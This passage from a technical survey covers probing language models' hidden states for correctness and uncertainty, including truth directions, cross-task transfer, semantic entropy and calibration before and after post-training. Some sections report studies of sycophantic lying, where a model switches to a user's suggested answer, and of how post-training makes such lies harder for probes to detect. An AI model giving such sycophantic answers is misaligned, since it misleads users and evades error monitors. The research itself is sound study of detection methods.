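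As in Lu's experiments, the information that predicted correctness was mostly linked to the model's confidence. However, the evidence that incorrectness has separate features is weak. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some would have passed by chance. These would also have no effect and predict nothing. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their label.

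Removing 55 confounded features raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%, but it also cut average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205, about what a model gets by putting 95% on one option and 5% on another. A model that is this certain and right 63% of the time is very overconfident. Patel and colleagues describe the features as harmful because of the accuracy gain. Their study did not measure calibration, but its figures suggest that the features carried uncertainty the model needed.

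### Evidence that probes read more than belief

The best evidence for a signal of correctness itself comes from *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). Cho, Wu and colleagues fitted probes on TruthfulQA, which supplies correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so topic and difficulty are the same for both. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97 in eight instruct models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and 0.80 to 0.84 in three small GPT-2 base models.

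Cho and colleagues also tested whether the probe was just reading an answer's length or exact wording. A probe given only the answer's length had an AUROC of 0.54, and balancing the lengths of right and wrong answers lowered the main probe's score by only 1.3%. They then wrote five paraphrases of each answer. A probe tested on unseen paraphrases still reached 0.926, so it was not relying on exact wording.

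On TruthfulQA, the probe also separated correct from incorrect answers much better than Qwen2-7B's own judgement, P(True), with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.64. The probe must therefore have ranked many pairs of answers correctly that P(True) ranked wrongly. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) did about as well as the internal signal (0.93 to 0.95, against 0.91 to 0.97), so the information beyond self-judgement appeared only where questions invited popular misconceptions.

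The signal also affected what the models wrote. Moving Qwen2-7B's hidden states along the probe's direction changed its error rate on TruthfulQA from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while moving them in random directions had almost no effect.

Cho and colleagues found that the signal occupied between two and eight dimensions of the hidden state, but they leave open what those dimensions encode. The answers came from the dataset rather than from the models, and incorrect answers on TruthfulQA often repeat well-known myths. A probe could learn to recognise claims that resemble popular myths, and it would still recognise them when they were paraphrased. Probes fitted only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, which fits this explanation better than the explanation that probes detect a general signal of truth.

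## Whether probes carry over to new tasks

Researchers test whether a probe carries over by fitting it on one task and applying it unchanged to another. If a model represents its confidence along the same direction in its hidden states for every task, a probe fitted on trivia should also work on chemistry and arithmetic. If the probe has instead picked up cues that are each tied to one kind of question, it should fail when the questions change.

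Much of this work concerns truth directions. Researchers give a model true and false statements, usually ones it did not write, and fit a probe to tell them apart. Such a probe measures whether the model represents a statement as true, which is related to, but different from, how likely the model's own answer is to be right.

### Losing the ranking and losing the scale

A probe that fails on a new task may have stopped ranking right answers above wrong ones, or its probabilities may be too high or too low, or both. Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.95 to 60 answers, of which 45 are right (75%), and 0.30 to 40 answers, of which 4 are right (10%). Both probabilities are 20 points too high, so the ECE is 0.20. But the AUROC is 0.81, and subtracting 0.20 from each probability would make the probe perfectly calibrated. If instead half the answers in each group were right, the AUROC would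 be 0.5, and rescaling the probabilities would not help the probe separate right answers from wrong ones.

If a probe's scores lose only their scale on a new task, that is weak evidence that the model has not retained its uncertainty, for the same reason as in the temperature experiment of Kadavath and colleagues. It is still a practical problem, because choosing the constant that corrects the scale requires some marked answers from the new task.

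In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on simple statements such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1". The probe was a small neural network that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023. They then applied it to 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B, an older base model. The AUROC at the last layer was 0.77, but accuracy was only 64% with the usual threshold of 0.5. The best threshold averaged 0.89 and raised accuracy to 73%. The Qwen probe of Xi and colleagues also kept its ranking but lost its scale on MATH-500, although it kept both on EntityQuestions.

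### Layer, difficulty and instructions

A loss of ranking is more serious, but it may depend on where and how researchers fitted the probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted linear probes at every layer of four small instruct models. Their statements ranged from simple facts ("The city of Paris is in France") to negations, counting problems and arithmetic. The study measured only ranking, and its main results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

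A probe for simple facts was almost perfect from layer 4 of 32, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so it almost always ranked false negations above true ones. These layers probably encode the association between Paris and France, for example, but not yet the effect of the word "not". At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation linked to truth, and a direction unaffected by negation explained about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12. By the middle of the network, the direction unaffected by negation was dominant, and the simple-fact probe also worked on negated statements. A researcher who tested only layer 7 would have wrongly concluded that the model has no general representation of truth.

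A probe can also fail on a harder version of the task it was fitted on. A probe fitted on two-city statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe refitted on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the hidden states contained information that the first probe had missed. The model can check a two-city list by looking up each city separately, but a longer list requires a running count.

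Probes found a weaker signal in arithmetic. Those fitted on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three, but under one prompt even a probe fitted on three-operation sums reached only 0.59. Harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the decline.

The directions also changed when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the new directions were almost orthogonal to the old ones. However, the instruction improved transfer between some tasks. A probe fitted on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts, negations and conjunctions without the instruction, but averaged 0.96 with it. The model may represent correctness more uniformly when prompted for a judgement.

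### General and narrow directions

A probe can also miss a general signal because a narrower one was more useful in its training data. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. On task A, both are 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A probe with weights (1, 3) scores true statements at 4 and false ones at −4. On task B, the first number is the same as before, but the second has the opposite sign. The probe now scores true statements at 1 − 3 = −2 and false ones at 2, so its AUROC falls from 1 to 0. The first number alone would have separated true from false statements perfectly on both tasks, and a probe fitted on both would have relied on it.

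Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that real models have truth directions ranging from general to domain-specific. In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, they fitted probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. But the probes were close to chance (about 0.55) on two kinds of dishonesty.

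One was sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a note in which a user claimed expertise and suggested an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. This label is debatable, because a model that defers to someone with a doctorate may have changed its estimate of the answer rather than hidden it.

In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. A probe fitted on this data scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance. This is partly because its training labels marked literally true statements as lies, so anything it had learned about literal truth lowered its score there.

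A single probe trained on all the datasets together performed about as well on each as the best probe for that dataset. To separate general from narrow directions, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe w on all domains and removed its direction from every hidden state h:

h_new = h − (w·h / w·w) w

This step removes everything along w. After it was repeated several times, probes fitted on single domains still worked well on their own domain but were near chance on others. There are therefore both general and narrow directions.

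It is less certain that the general direction corresponds to one quantity the model computes. Ying and colleagues trained the joint probe on examples from every domain they tested it on. With 8,192 numbers per hidden state, the probe could have combined several narrow directions, a possibility they also consider. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B, most narrow directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, but the general one slightly weakened it.

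Their work also shows why nearly orthogonal probes, like those of Cohen and colleagues, are weak evidence for separate signals. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights gives equal importance to every dimension, including many that barely vary. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data's hidden states:

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

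The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine similarity between their weights. Two probes can have very different weights and still rank the same statements in nearly the same order.

Post-training changed how these directions were arranged. A probe fitted on four of the ordinary kinds of statement (all but ethics) detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the post-trained versions. Qwen models showed a similar shift. The joint probe still detected sycophantic lying well in the post-trained 70-billion-parameter model, so the information was present but less aligned with other kinds of untruth. A warning signal trained only on factual errors could therefore miss more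 sycophantic answers after post-training.

### Which features survive a change of data

A probe can use features other than the raw hidden state. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 sets of features taken from a model as it answered. Their probes predicted whether the model's own answers were right, which bears more directly on uncertainty than tests on prewritten statements do. They used seven datasets in three groups: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. The table gives average AUROCs for linear probes on Qwen3-8B when they were tested on another dataset in the same group or on a different group.

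| Features given to the probe | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the question relative to the answer so far | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Hidden states averaged over layers and tokens | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last hidden state | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Spread of hidden states across layers, plus output entropy | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Highest token probability, averaged over the answer | 0.585 | 0.571 |
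| Output entropy alone | 0.389 | 0.421 |

The richest features transferred well between similar datasets but lost most of their ranking ability when the form of the question changed. The ranking ability of the feature set in the fourth row, which Srey and colleagues call internal variance, hardly changed. This set consists of output entropy and two measures of how much the hidden state varies from layer to layer. With only three numbers, a probe can learn little that is specific to one dataset.

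The entropy row shows that using a simple feature does not ensure that a probe carries over. A probe given a single number mainly learns whether high values mean right or wrong, and this relationship can reverse between datasets. The ranking of the features also changed considerably in Gemma 3 12B, so internal variance is not a solution for every model. Each probe was trained on only about 800 answers, which may have particularly disadvantaged the hidden states because they contain thousands of numbers.

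When the researchers trained and tested probes on the same dataset, internal variance was the best feature set for calibration, with the lowest average ECE across models (0.154). Seven other feature sets were better for ranking, with higher AUROCs.

Srey and colleagues also tested a larger change, from judging whole answers to judging single claims in longer texts. They trained a probe on the last hidden state, using 256 claims from biographies that Qwen3-8B wrote. The probe had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from that set but averaged 0.62 over eight further sets, on subjects such as books, cities and films. Probes trained on the seven question datasets also carried over to these texts to some extent, though in several cases their performance was close to chance.

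Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) report more successful transfer in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*. CORAL is a method for correcting a model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions. For each option j, a small neural network uses the hidden states over the option's text to estimate the error in the model's probability p_j. This error is 1 − p_j if the option is right and −p_j if it is wrong. CORAL then centres the estimates so that they sum to zero, adds each one to its p_j, and rescales the results into probabilities.

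The researchers trained the network on 10,000 questions about common sense and reading comprehension and applied it unchanged to four other test sets. These are averages over three 7-billion-parameter post-trained models, compared with ordinary prompting with worked examples:

| Test set | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 60.1% → 70.6% | 0.065 → 0.044 |
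| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 78.4% → 81.9% | 0.303 → 0.083 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 49.4% → 63.8% | 0.154 → 0.098 |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 47.2% → 49.1% | 0.128 → 0.043 |

Both measures improved for every model on every set. The lower ECE could come partly from a general reduction in overconfidence. But accuracy rises only if the correction moves right options above wrong ones, so some ranking within questions must have carried over. The network could have learned part of this ranking by correcting for the length or wording of options rather than by detecting correctness, since either can lead a model that scores options by the probability of their text to underrate a correct one.

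All the data was multiple choice, so CORAL's success is compatible with the results of Srey and colleagues, whose probes also transferred well when the question format stayed the same. The small accuracy gain on mathematics fits this pattern. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the direction they learned depends partly on the task.

### When a refitted probe also fails

If a refitted probe works on the new task, the transferred probe simply missed the information. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, therefore refitted their probes after each change to the statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged the word order, negated the statements or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the resulting text was to the model by its perplexity:

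perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

On simple true and false statements, linear probes, nonlinear probes and P(True) all started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All three AUROCs fell as perplexity rose, even though the researchers had refitted the probes. On MMLU, AUROCs fell about as fast for questions the model normally answered correctly as for the full set. Translation lowered AUROCs more than the perplexity of the translated text would predict.

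These results suggest that the representation itself depends on familiar wording. But a typo can make a statement harder to recognise, and a model that doesn't recognise a statement should be less sure whether it is true. Lower AUROC in this case is compatible with well-calibrated uncertainty, which Haller and colleagues did not measure. Negation, by contrast, did not reduce the performance of refitted nonlinear probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that earlier failures on negated statements came from the trained probes and not from the model.

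Servedio and colleagues found a more troubling failure when they trained probes on the models' own answers. They asked Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B each TriviaQA question ten times and kept the questions that a model answered correctly about half the time. They trained probes on the answers to these questions and tested the probes on questions from other trivia sites. Average accuracy was only 55% to 59%, and choosing a better threshold did not help, so the problem was not just the scale of the probes' scores. Because right and wrong answers came from the same questions, the result resembles the weak within-question discrimination that Xi and colleagues found.

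A probe may also fail because the model has no internal uncertainty to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divided wrong answers by whether they depended on the subject of the question. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates the two names. The researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

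In Llama 3 8B, a probe at the last token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93. For associated errors, the probe's AUROC was 0.69, and token probability was no better than chance (0.49). Associated errors also had low output entropy, like correct answers, so the model gave them with high confidence. In Lu's terms, they resemble wrong answers that the model endorses.

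This affects transfer because the mix of errors differs between tasks. Associated errors made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of those about the most popular. If a single probe had these two AUROCs, its overall AUROC would be their average, weighted by each type's share of the errors. It would be 0.91 if a tenth of the errors were associated and 0.74 if four fifths were. The probe would appear to transfer badly even though it detected each type of error as well as before.

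Cheang and colleagues found the same division when they fine-tuned the model to refuse questions. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of questions with associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that type.

### How far failed transfer counts against retained uncertainty

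When a probe fails to transfer to a new task, this is good evidence that not every probe fitted on a narrow task finds a universal confidence signal. It is much weaker evidence that the model no longer represents its uncertainty. The counting probes of Poulis and colleagues and the joint probe of Ying and colleagues both recovered information that a transferred probe had missed.

The evidence that a model has lost its internal uncertainty is stronger when probes refitted on varied data from the new task also fail, as they did on trivia answers in the study by Servedio and colleagues. Even then, the model may have been equally sure of its right and wrong answers, and so had no uncertainty about them to lose. To attribute the loss to post-training, researchers would also need to show that a refitted probe succeeds on the base model with the same questions and answers.

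Successful transfer is more informative, provided the new task does not share the old one's superficial cues. Probes that still rank answers well when both the subject and the form of the question change are the best candidates for measuring a general signal. So far, probes have usually kept only part of their ranking ability on new tasks, and their probabilities often need recalibrating with labeled answers from the new task.

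## Single-pass probes compared with repeated sampling

Researchers can also estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ. This requires neither hidden states nor known correct answers, so it works on models that researchers can only query. But it takes several times the compute of a single answer, and it works only if the model still gives varied answers after post-training.

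### Semantic entropy

The usual measure of this variation is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe three steps. The first is to sample several answers to a question, typically five to ten. The second is to group them by meaning. A separate model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The third is to compute the entropy over the groups, where p_k is the share of answers in group k:

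H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Suppose a model answers "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" ten times. Six answers mean 1889, three mean 1887 and one means 1900. The entropy is

H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and log 10 = 2.30 if all ten differed. The calculation does not use the correct answer, so the entropy would still be 0.90 if the tower had opened in 1887.

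Unlike entropy, the share of the largest group (0.6 here) can serve as a probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models are well calibrated by this measure when they answer immediately, even with a billion parameters or fewer. When they reasoned before answering mathematics problems, they became underconfident.

### When every sample agrees

Post-training can remove the variation that sampling measures. Reinforcement learning favours a model that always gives its most likely answer, so ten samples may all give the same answer. The semantic entropy is then zero, even on questions the model gets wrong.

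Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, calls this response homogenization. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B:

| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with all ten answers in one group | 1.0% | 28.5% |
| Average number of groups | 9.26 | 3.58 |
| Average semantic entropy | 2.16 | 0.83 |

When all the sampled answers to a question fall into one group, they show no variation in meaning to measure. Liu therefore also computed token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over a single answer. Of the full set of 790 questions, 40% had only one group. On these, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while token entropy reached 0.603.

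Token entropy can detect doubt that ten samples miss. If a model gives the decisive word of its answer a probability of 0.9, all ten samples will contain that word 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). When they do, sampling can't distinguish that probability from 0.999, but token entropy can (0.33 versus 0.01).

The post-trained model's output probabilities still carried a little information about its errors. Over all 790 questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.599, compared with 0.548 for semantic entropy. On GSM8K, token entropy reached 0.724, but answer length predicted errors better (0.849).

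The measured rate of homogenization depends heavily on the method used to group answers. Liu's main method groups answers that share enough pairs of adjacent characters, so it responds to wording as well as meaning. When Liu used entailment models instead, only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions had a single group. Methods based on text embeddings gave much higher rates. For the post-trained Mistral-7B, the rate was 1.0% by character pairs, but 78% with one embedding program and 92% with another on a subset of 50 questions. The two programs' group counts per question were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so at least one program may be a poor measure of meaning, though Liu takes the two high rates as confirmation. Answer length also affects the rate. On 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens reduced Qwen's rate from 32% to 8%.

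The training recipe also affects the rate. In Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B, the rate by character pairs rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. In Tulu 3, built on Llama 3.1 8B, it was only 0.5% after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Liu could not separate the training stages for Qwen, which had the largest effect.

The lost variation may be recoverable. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the wording of a question accounted for more of the variation in answers from Llama 2's chat version than from its base version. Sampling answers to several paraphrases might therefore reveal doubt that repeating a single prompt does not. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead adds a training reward that makes agreement between samples track correctness.

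### Predicting semantic entropy from one hidden state

Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, so they needed repeated sampling only during training. For each training question, they saved a hidden state from one answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They labeled each question as high or low entropy and fitted a logistic probe to predict the label from the hidden state. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

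Across several models and four question sets, the probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They worked almost as well at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. In one test, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each prompt. Llama 2 7B's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too, even though its training prompts contained no such passages. Question format explains some of the highest AUROCs. One question set mixed yes-or-no questions with open ones, and a probe can predict low entropy there just by recognising a yes-or-no question.

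Kossen and colleagues also used these probes to detect wrong answers. On familiar question sets, they did about as well as probes trained on correctness. On question sets left out of training, their AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher on average, depending on the model. This may be because variation in answers is a property of the model itself, while a correctness probe may learn which topics the model got wrong in the training data. Full sampling still detected errors better than either kind of probe, but it took about ten times as much computation.

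More recently, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, applied the idea to a model that searches the web. Qwen-1.5B answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. It ran the whole process 20 times per question, and the semantic entropy of the final answers determined whether a question counted as high or low uncertainty. A second component then had to predict this label from what the first passed on:

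| Information passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and information from the hidden state | 0.874 | 0.893 |

The hidden state clearly contained information about the variation that the other signals lacked. However, the accuracies should be compared with a baseline. In a sample of 600 questions, about 79% counted as highly uncertain under a strict threshold. If the same threshold applied here, always predicting "high" would have matched the accuracy of the description in words.

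The researchers chose a small model because a stronger one might have given the same answer too often, so their result does not show how well the method works on a heavily homogenized model. They also did not test whether the hidden state predicted correctness or whether the predictions were calibrated.

### Variation and correctness as training targets

A probe trained on semantic entropy learns how much a model's answers vary. A probe trained on graded answers learns how often they are right. These targets can differ sharply, as four possible sets of ten samples show:

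| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| All the same, right | 0 | 1.0 |
| All the same, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Six right, three and one wrong in different ways | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| Three right, six and one wrong in different ways | 0.90 | 0.3 |

An entropy probe learns to give the first two cases the same score, and homogenization makes these cases more common. A probe trained on a homogenized model's semantic entropy could therefore predict its target perfectly and still miss every error the model repeats.

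Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated errors in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. They then compared how well several methods told right answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the four models and two question sets:

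| Method | Varied errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Correctness probe, same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Correctness probe, other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because their entropy is about zero and correct answers cannot score lower. The probes also did worse on these errors but stayed well above chance. The hidden states evidently contained information related to correctness that variation between samples did not show.

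This information may not reflect the model's own uncertainty. Tan and colleagues fitted a probe to Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states as it read Qwen2.5-7B's science answers. This probe detected Qwen's self-consistent errors better than a probe on Qwen's own hidden states (0.874 against 0.825), possibly because the larger model could answer more of the questions correctly. Self-consistent errors are also unlikely to disappear as models grow. In the Qwen and Llama families, they were about as frequent or slightly more frequent in larger models, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer.

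### A probe compared with ten votes

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) directly compares correctness probes with sampling for judge models, which read two responses to a prompt, reason about them and decide which is better. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and to provide training rewards, so a confident wrong verdict can do harm.

The researchers fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the judge's last token, using the Brier score as the penalty and about 23,000 labelled comparisons as the data. They also prompted the judge to express its uncertainty in words before its verdict, so the probe could draw on that text as well. For the sampling method, they ran the judge ten times and took the share of votes for the most common verdict as its confidence. These are the ECEs for two of the judges:

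| Test set | Llama 70B: stated | Llama 70B: ten votes | Llama 70B: probe | Qwen 32B: stated | Qwen 32B: ten votes | Qwen 32B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| PPE Preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

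The probes' training data resembled the first two sets but not the last two. On JudgeBench, the probes remained better calibrated than voting, but they became underconfident on RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate.

The probe's advantage in discrimination was much smaller. On JudgeBench, its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for semantic entropy. It beat semantic entropy for five judges, by at most 0.055. Xi and colleagues likewise found that choosing answers by probe score was barely more accurate than majority voting. Most of the gain for judges was therefore in calibration, and fitting to labelled verdicts tends to improve calibration anyway. A fairer test would recalibrate the vote shares on the same labels.

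Three of the seven judges had received further reinforcement learning for judging. This training did not consistently weaken the signal that the probes used. With it, the refitted probe's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.55 for Llama 8B and from 0.58 to 0.63 for Llama 70B, but fell from 0.71 to 0.69 for Qwen 32B.

The saving in computation is clearer. Ten votes require ten complete runs of reasoning, and semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers. A linear probe on an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4,000 multiplications, while the model itself needs roughly 8 billion for every token it writes. Radharapu and colleagues put the total computation for probing at about a tenth of that for voting. But their probe requires access to hidden states and thousands of labelled verdicts, and may need refitting whenever the judge changes.

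### The path through the layers

A probe can also use the way a hidden state develops from layer to layer. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, tracked the update m that each layer's small neural network adds to the hidden state. They described the path these updates trace with eleven measures. One of them compares the distance travelled in a straight line with the total length of the path:

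coherence = ‖m_1 + … + m_ℓ‖ / (‖m_1‖ + … + ‖m_ℓ‖)

Two updates of (3, 0) and (4, 0) point the same way, so their coherence is 1. Updates of (3, 0) and (0, 4) cover a path of length 7 but end 5 from the start, so their coherence is 0.71. Other measures include whether an update opposes the sum of the earlier ones.

The researchers gave a linear probe these measures and the probability of the model's chosen option. They tested nine post-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of four-option questions. To score a method, they sorted answers by confidence, computed the error rate among the k most confident answers for every k, and averaged these rates. The probe scored better than the option's probability alone in 41 of 45 comparisons. On MMLU, the average error rate fell from 50.5% to 28.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 7.3% to 5.3% for Qwen2.5 72B. In 24 of the 45, the probe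 matched or beat a more flexible probe that read the full hidden states at every layer.

Despite the paper's title, this score measures only ranking. The probe's raw probabilities also can't be read as calibrated confidence, because the fitting method gives right and wrong answers equal total weight. If the measures contained no information, the probe would put the chance of error at 50% for every answer, even for a model that was wrong only 10% of the time. Its outputs would need recalibrating before anyone could compare them with vote shares. Eusebi and colleagues did not compare the probe with repeated sampling. In preliminary tests on question sets left out of the fitting, the probe beat the option's probability only some of the time.

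## The same model before and after post-training

A probe that works well on a finished assistant shows that the model contains information about its reliability, but not whether it had more of that information before post-training or represented it differently. To find out what the model retains, researchers have to run the same test on its base version. They can fit a new probe on each version's hidden states (a refit probe), or fit a probe on one version, usually the base model, and apply it unchanged to the other (a transferred probe).

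Suppose a base model's hidden state has only two numbers and is (1, 0) for every right answer and (−1, 0) for every wrong one. A probe with weights (1, 0) and no intercept gives these answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Post-training could then have any of these effects:

| Right answers after post-training | Wrong answers after post-training | Transferred probe | Refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|
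| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | AUROC 1, same probabilities | AUROC 1 |
| (4, 0) | (2, 0) | AUROC 1, but probabilities of 0.98 and 0.88 | AUROC 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, −1) | AUROC 0.5 | AUROC 1 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | AUROC 0.5 | AUROC 0.5 |

If a transferred probe still ranks answers well, the model has kept the information and the direction that carries it, though the probabilities may need rescaling. If only a refit probe works, the model has kept the information but represents it along another direction. If both fail, the information may be gone, or the model may now represent it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

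Post-training also changes some answers, so the same question may be marked right for the base model and wrong for the assistant. Most researchers avoid this problem by showing both versions the same prewritten statements. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it then measures how each version represents truth rather than how confident it is in its own answers.

### Truth directions in base and post-trained models

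In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had received only SFT and with Meta's final instruct version. For each version, they subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting truth directions were very similar in all three.

They also used each direction t as a probe, p = sigmoid(t·h). They had six sets of statements, and tested the probe on each set after fitting it on the other five. These are the accuracies in per cent:

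| Statements about | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on instruct model | Base probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

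On the instruct model, the transferred probe averaged 93.2% and the refit probe 92.7%. Results for the SFT version and for Mistral 7B were similar. Du and colleagues also steered the instruct model by adding the base model's direction to its hidden states. This switched the model's verdict between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding the instruct model's own direction did.

The same method did detect a change in how the model refuses harmful requests. Adding the instruct model's own refusal direction made that model refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. The similarity of the truth directions is therefore not just due to a method that cannot detect differences.

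These results are good evidence that post-training preserved a direction for simple factual truth. They are weaker evidence about uncertainty, because statements such as "The otter is a mammal" involve little uncertainty, and Du and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration. Post-training may not preserve the direction for every kind of untruth, since Ying and colleagues found that sycophantic lying became less aligned with other untruths after post-training.

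### Patching between versions

Du and colleagues also examined where the models store facts. They ran a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one hidden state with the corresponding one from a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France". They then measured how far the output had moved towards "TRUE":

M = log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

Repeating this for every layer and token gave a map of which layers and tokens matter. On seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and post-trained versions of Llama had correlations of about 0.98 or higher. The researchers first set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the correlations mainly show that the same places stand out in both versions.

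Patching hidden states from the base model into a post-trained one nearly always changed the output as the post-trained model's own states would. Patching from the post-trained model into the base model often failed to do this. Post-trained models can evidently still use the base model's representations of facts, but they have also developed new ones that the base model cannot use. A base model's failure to use a post-trained model's hidden state therefore doesn't show that the post-trained model has lost anything.

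### Entropy neurons

If post-training mostly stretches the scale of a model's scores, as the temperature experiment of Kadavath and colleagues suggests, some part of the network should control that scale. Earlier research had identified candidates called entropy neurons. A neuron is a single unit in a layer's small neural network, and it adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by its activation, to the hidden state. In an entropy neuron, w is long but favours almost no token over any other. The model rescales the final hidden state before computing its scores, so adding a long vector shrinks the contribution of everything else. The scores move closer together and their order hardly changes, much as if the model had divided them by a temperature.

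Du and colleagues searched for these neurons in the last layer. With u_i as the output layer's vector for token i, they computed

LogitVar(w) = variance over i of (u_i·w) / (‖u_i‖ ‖w‖),

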